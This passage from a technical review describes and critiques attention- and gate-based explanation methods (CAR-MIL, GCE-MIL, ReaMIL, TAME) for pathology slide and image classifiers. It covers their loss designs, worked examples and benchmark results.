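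Training adds two terms to the usual loss. The first subtracts the counterfactual logits from the factual ones, applies a softmax to the differences, and penalizes a low value for the correct class. Suppose the factual logits for two classes are 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Counterfactual logits of 1 and 1 give differences of 2 and 0, and the correct class gets 0.88. Counterfactual logits of 0 and −2 give differences of 3 and 3, and the correct class gets only 0.5, because both logits fell equally. The second term keeps the two sets of attention scores close, measured by either their average absolute difference or the cosine between them.

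The digit tasks of Hense and colleagues allow an independent test because training never uses the labels of individual digits. On the task with the digits 8 and 9, CAR-MIL was no better than ordinary attention at finding supporting digits. When the score also included opposing digits, CAR-MIL reached 89.7 out of 100, compared with 53.1 for ordinary attention, so the whole gain came from its second map, which shows opposing evidence. Classifying one digit at a time with an ordinary network, which requires no new training, scored almost as high, at 87.7. On the task with pairs of consecutive digits, CAR-MIL's lead over this method was larger (84.6 against 78.5).

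CAR-MIL did not reduce accuracy on slides overall and seemed to help with harder tasks. With the cosine version, the AUC for predicting a mutation in lung tumours rose from 74.0 to 78.1, though results varied by about four points between runs. No version was best at both this task and identifying tumour patches in lymph nodes. On the second task, the cosine version scored slightly lower than ordinary attention (91.7 against 93.2), and the version based on absolute differences scored higher (94.8).

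The counterfactual map is also probably not a small change to the factual one. On breast tissue slides, the two maps had a correlation of −0.67 in the version based on absolute differences. Two sets of scores can be numerically close and still rank the patches in nearly opposite orders. The counterfactual map is better read as a learned guess at opposing evidence than as the smallest change that would alter the decision.

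### Sufficient and necessary patches

In GCE-MIL, Li and Su define good evidence by how the prediction changes when the network sees only part of a slide. A set of patches is sufficient if the prediction stays nearly the same with those patches alone, and necessary if it changes substantially without them. They also require recoverability, meaning that the graded gates used in training and the final yes-or-no selection should give nearly the same prediction.

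GCE-MIL adds a gate π_i between 0 and 1 for each patch to an existing network. A penalty applies when the average gate exceeds 0.05, which pushes the network to work with about 5 percent of the patches. Another part of the loss ties the gates to eight written descriptions, such as "mitotic activity", which a separate model trained on pathology images and text compares with each patch. If r_im is how well patch i matches description m, the coverage of that description is

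1 − Π_i (1 − π_i r_im)

where Π means multiplying over all patches. Two fully selected patches with matches of 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Another patch with a match of 0.5 raises this only to 0.95, so similar patches add less and less. After training, the method keeps patches with gates above 0.5 and adds others until the coverage is high enough.

The next table shows how the score changed, averaged over nine datasets, when the network received only the chosen patches or everything except them:

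| Chosen patches | Kept alone | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

GCE-MIL is far ahead by these measures, and it also raised the average F1 score by 0.024. But Li and Su designed its training to encourage the same properties that the table measures. They train the network and its gates together, so the network learns to depend on the selected patches. An ordinary attention network isn't trained to do this and can spread its evidence across many patches.

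They also searched breast tissue slides for separate groups of eight patches that each preserved the prediction of an ordinary attention network, and found at least two such groups in 73 percent of slides. As with the lane markings in the steering test, removing patches may therefore have little effect because the image contains redundant information, not because the attention map is wrong.

The written descriptions also make the selection more plausible by design, because they favour patches that a pathologist would recognise as relevant. But they don't control which features the network uses in those patches. It could still use staining differences in a patch full of dividing cells.

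### Giving attention a budget

*ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) also learns a gate for every patch, then runs the network on all of the slide's patches, on the selected ones, and on the remainder. The loss rewards predicting the correct class from all patches. It penalises giving that class a probability below 0.9 from the selected patches or a high probability from the remainder. Further terms favour selecting few patches and patches that lie close together.

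Adding these terms did not reduce accuracy. The AUC for distinguishing two types of lung cancer rose from 0.969 to 0.983, and the AUC for two other tasks rose by less than 0.01. The lung slides have about 6,000 patches on average, but the network needed only 8.2 patches to give the correct class a probability of 0.9. It needed 16.0 for breast cancer and 7.2 for prostate cancer.

These small numbers show that the training worked, since the loss was designed to produce them. Jung and colleagues report them only for ReaMIL, so the numbers don't show an advantage over attention. Jung and colleagues consider the measure undefined for ordinary networks, which have no selector, but it can be computed from any ranking of patches, including one by attention weight or by each patch's evidence.

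In the lung task, the probability of the correct class with the remaining patches was 0.000. Jung and colleagues conclude that those patches don't help to predict the class. But with only two classes, this figure means that the network gave the wrong class a probability of almost 1 on almost every slide. If the remaining patches held no information about the class, the network would be right about as often as chance. To be wrong so reliably, it has to use information about the class in those patches to predict the opposite one. The loss permits this because it only rewards a low probability of the correct class. Training the network to give both classes equal probability on the remaining patches would be a better way to make the selection exclusive.

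### Training an explainer for a finished network

*TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023), short for "trainable attention mechanism for explanations", freezes a trained VGG-16 or ResNet-50 and attaches a module that combines feature maps from three layers into one map per class, with a sigmoid gate at every location. During training, TAME enlarges the map for the predicted class, multiplies the image by it, and runs the frozen network again on the result. The loss is lower if the network still predicts the same class, and higher if the highlighted areas are large or ragged.

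The original prediction never passes through these gates, so deleting the module would not change the classifier. Despite the name, a TAME map is therefore a post-hoc explanation. Ntrougkas and colleagues also describe it this way, and contrast it with the module of Jetley and colleagues, which is trained together with the network it explains. TAME has a practical advantage when a hospital or company can't replace a network it already uses. BLA also works this way if only its selection module is trained and the original network still makes the predictions.

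On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured the average loss of confidence after multiplying each image by its map, and again after keeping only the highest 15 percent of pixels. RISE, which tests thousands of random masks for every image, is included for comparison:

| Network | Pixels | Grad-CAM | RISE | TAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Whole map | 32.1% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| VGG-16 | Top 15% | 84.2% | 78.7% | 73.3% |
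| ResNet-50 | Whole map | 13.6% | 11.1% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Top 15% | 78.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% |

TAME matches or beats Grad-CAM in every row and needs one pass through the network, where RISE needs 4,000 or 8,000. But TAME's training rewards almost the same quantity that the tests measure, confidence on the masked image. The researchers also chose the final version of the module by its results, on separate images, in the test that keeps only the top 15 percent of pixels. Grad-CAM has no such training, yet the two are practically equal on that test with ResNet-50.

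Because the classifier is frozen, it can't learn to interpret signals that the module encodes in the mask. But the module can still learn to exploit the classifier's existing responses to certain patterns. For example, a mask with the outline of a padlock might raise the network's confidence in "padlock" through its shape alone. Comparing the map with the effect of changing the same regions in other ways, such as blurring them or replacing them with realistic content, would help detect this.
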